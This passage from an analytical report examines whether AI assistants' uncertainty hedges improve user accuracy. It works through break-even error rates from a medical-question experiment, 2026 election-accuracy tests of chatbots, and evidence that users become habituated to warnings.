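None of this general evidence concerns AI assistants, and there are reasons to expect them to differ. Coppock and Green (2015) list four ways in which laboratory and field studies usually differ: the people, the context, the treatment and how researchers measure the outcome. The treatment is an unusual problem with assistants because it changes over time. A government can send out the same postcard ten years later, but the answers in the medical experiment came from a July 2023 system. People who read "I'm not sure" today have also had years to form an opinion of what chatbots get wrong.

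*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single study as information about one configuration of model, task and users, not about the effects of AI in general. About a third of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used a simulated AI, so they did not test a real configuration.

The AI's error rate differs between the laboratory and real use, and this difference is easier to correct for because it is a number. Experimenters often make the AI wrong half the time, but people wouldn't keep using an assistant that was wrong that often.

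### The same hedge with a better assistant

A hedge can lower accuracy when the AI is right, by making people doubt a good answer, and raise it when the AI is wrong. Kim and colleagues estimated the two effects separately by comparing hedged and plain answers within each group that saw hedges:

| Hedge | AI's answer | Accuracy without hedge | Accuracy with hedge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | Right | 92.2% | 89.2% | −3.0 points |
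| First-person | Wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% | +8.4 points |
| Impersonal | Right | 94.8% | 83.1% | −11.7 points |
| Impersonal | Wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% | +15.2 points |

If e is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, the effect of a first-person hedge on the accuracy of the answers that carry it is:

net change = 8.4 × e − 3.0 × (1 − e)

When half of the answers are wrong, as in the experiment, the net change is a gain of 2.7 points (4.2 − 1.5). When a tenth are wrong, it is a loss of about 1.9 points (0.8 − 2.7). The two effects balance when e, the share of wrong answers, is 3.0 ÷ (3.0 + 8.4), or about 26 percent. For impersonal hedges, they balance at about 43 percent. A phrase that helps users of an inaccurate assistant can therefore hurt users of a more accurate one, even if readers respond to it in the same way.

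This calculation assumes that the hedges are unrelated to whether the answer is right, as in the experiment. It also assumes that people would react to a hedge the same way if the assistant were more accurate. But people who are used to good answers might ignore the hedge, or take it more seriously because they seldom see a mistake.

The estimates are also very imprecise. Each percentage in the table comes from fewer than 200 answers to only four questions. A simple calculation gives a margin of error of about 6 points on the 3.0-point loss and about 10 points on the 8.4-point gain, so either effect could be zero. The break-even point would be 6 percent if the true loss were 1 point and the true gain 15, and 60 percent if the loss were 6 and the gain 4. The 26 percent figure is therefore useful mainly as a reminder that a break-even point may exist.

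Hedging looks more helpful when whole groups are compared. Kim and colleagues found that people in the groups that saw hedges did better on the AI's wrong answers than people who never saw a hedge, and no worse on its right ones. If that is correct, hedging some answers would help at any error rate, perhaps because it makes people more careful with all of them. Consistent with this, the group that saw first-person hedges did better even on wrong answers that carried no hedge (43.6 percent, against 33.0 percent in the group without hedges). But this comparison has wide margins of error too, and a better assistant would make fewer mistakes for careful people to catch.

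The formula also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. If following a wrong answer does five times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the break-even point is 3.0 ÷ (3.0 + 5 × 8.4), or about 7 percent, so even a fairly accurate assistant could reasonably hedge its answers about medicines.

### How often are assistants wrong?

Tests of election questions in 2026 produced very different error rates. Before the November US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services with questions that people commonly type into Google. Its founder, Page Gardner, reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9 percent of October's answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. Across all questions, including ones about candidates, 5.1 percent of answers had a clear factual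 error.

On the voting questions, one in ten of ChatGPT's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in three of Claude's. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, a story for the US broadcaster NPR, McQue (2026) reports that Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit that ran the test said it got comparable results on the web interface.

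Other tests used different standards. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) found that 29 percent of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but that only 12 percent could seriously mislead a voter. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) described a Forum AI study in which nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

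The table applies Kim and colleagues' estimates to some of these rates:

| Share of answers wrong | Where the rate comes from | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | Seven services, all election questions | −2.4 points | −10.3 points |
| 10% | ChatGPT, voting questions | −1.9 points | −9.0 points |
| 13.9% | Seven services, voting questions | −1.4 points | −8.0 points |
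| 33% | Claude, voting questions | +0.8 points | −2.7 points |
| 50% | The medical experiment | +2.7 points | +1.8 points |

A wrong detail in a long answer isn't the same as a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, so these are illustrations rather than forecasts. Voting rules also differ between states and change from year to year, which probably makes questions about them harder than most questions people ask. Still, at the error rates of most of these services, randomly placed hedges would make people slightly less accurate on the hedged answers.

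### Hedging the right answers

No company would place hedges at random on purpose. When hedges depend on how likely an answer is to be wrong, the error rate that matters is the one among hedged answers, not the one among all answers. Suppose an assistant gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong and puts a first-person hedge on 100 answers. By Kim and colleagues' estimates, the results would be:

| Wrong answers among the 100 hedged | Change in the number of questions people get right |
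|---|---|
| 10 (no better than random) | 1.9 fewer |
| 40 | 1.6 more |
| 80 | 6.1 more |

A calibrated assistant could make its hedging help more than it hurts by hedging only the answers that are more than about 26 percent likely to be wrong. The threshold would be lower where mistakes do more harm.

Even in the best case in this table, the improvement is modest. The assistant flags 80 of its 100 mistakes, and people avoid about 7 of those because of the hedge. A calibrated hedge might do better in practice if people learned that it usually indicated a mistake. Participants in the medical experiment could not have learned this, because it was not true of the hedges they saw.

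### Seeing the same warning every day

Participants in the medical experiment saw four hedges in about 20 minutes. Kim and colleagues warn that people may behave differently when they can use a system repeatedly. One possible reason is habituation, a weaker response to something after repeated exposure.

Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested warnings in everyday use. For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users had a browser extension that checked their ordinary conversations. It used a separate AI model, by default from a different company than the chatbot's, to look for 14 kinds of problem in each exchange, including overconfidence and possibly invented facts. When the model found one, a small label appeared under the answer, which users could click for an explanation.

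Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of the risks. One wrote that "chatbots may be inaccurate more often than I had previously thought". But the researchers found that greater awareness did not necessarily lead to visible changes in behavior. A study of this size could easily miss a small change, and the warnings covered much more than uncertainty. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that people who notice a warning will act on it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a similar result from another study, in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not make particular pieces of AI misinformation less influential.

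The *Safety Nudges* study doesn't show that people responded to the warnings at first and then stopped. As evidence of habituation, Elangovan and colleagues cite earlier research on privacy and security warnings, which found that people pay less attention to warnings that are frequent or vague. Warnings that interrupt people may work better, but they are also more annoying. A hedge at the start of an answer doesn't interrupt people, and a standard phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" is very vague. People probably get used to such hedges, but there is little direct evidence of how quickly this happens.

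If habituation weakened both effects of a hedge equally, a hedge would still help when more than 26 percent of the hedged answers were wrong, but its effects would be smaller. The two effects may not weaken equally, though. Because checking an answer takes effort and doubting it doesn't, people might stop checking but continue to doubt. If the gain on wrong answers fell from 8.4 to 3.0 points and the loss on right answers stayed at 3.0, a hedge would help only when more than half of the hedged answers were wrong.

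People may also stop responding to hedges because they have learned that the hedges mean little, which is a better reason than habituation. Suppose someone checks ten hedged answers. If 10 percent of hedged answers are wrong, there is a 35 percent chance that all ten are right, and a person who finds no mistakes will reasonably conclude that the warnings are a formality. If 40 percent are wrong, the chance of finding no mistakes is below 1 percent.

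Learning could make a good hedge more effective over time, as it did in the calibrated version of the Marvin game. But those participants got feedback after every round, whereas an assistant's users usually find out whether an answer was right only if they check it. Someone who checks one in twenty hedged answers would need to see 200 to complete ten checks.
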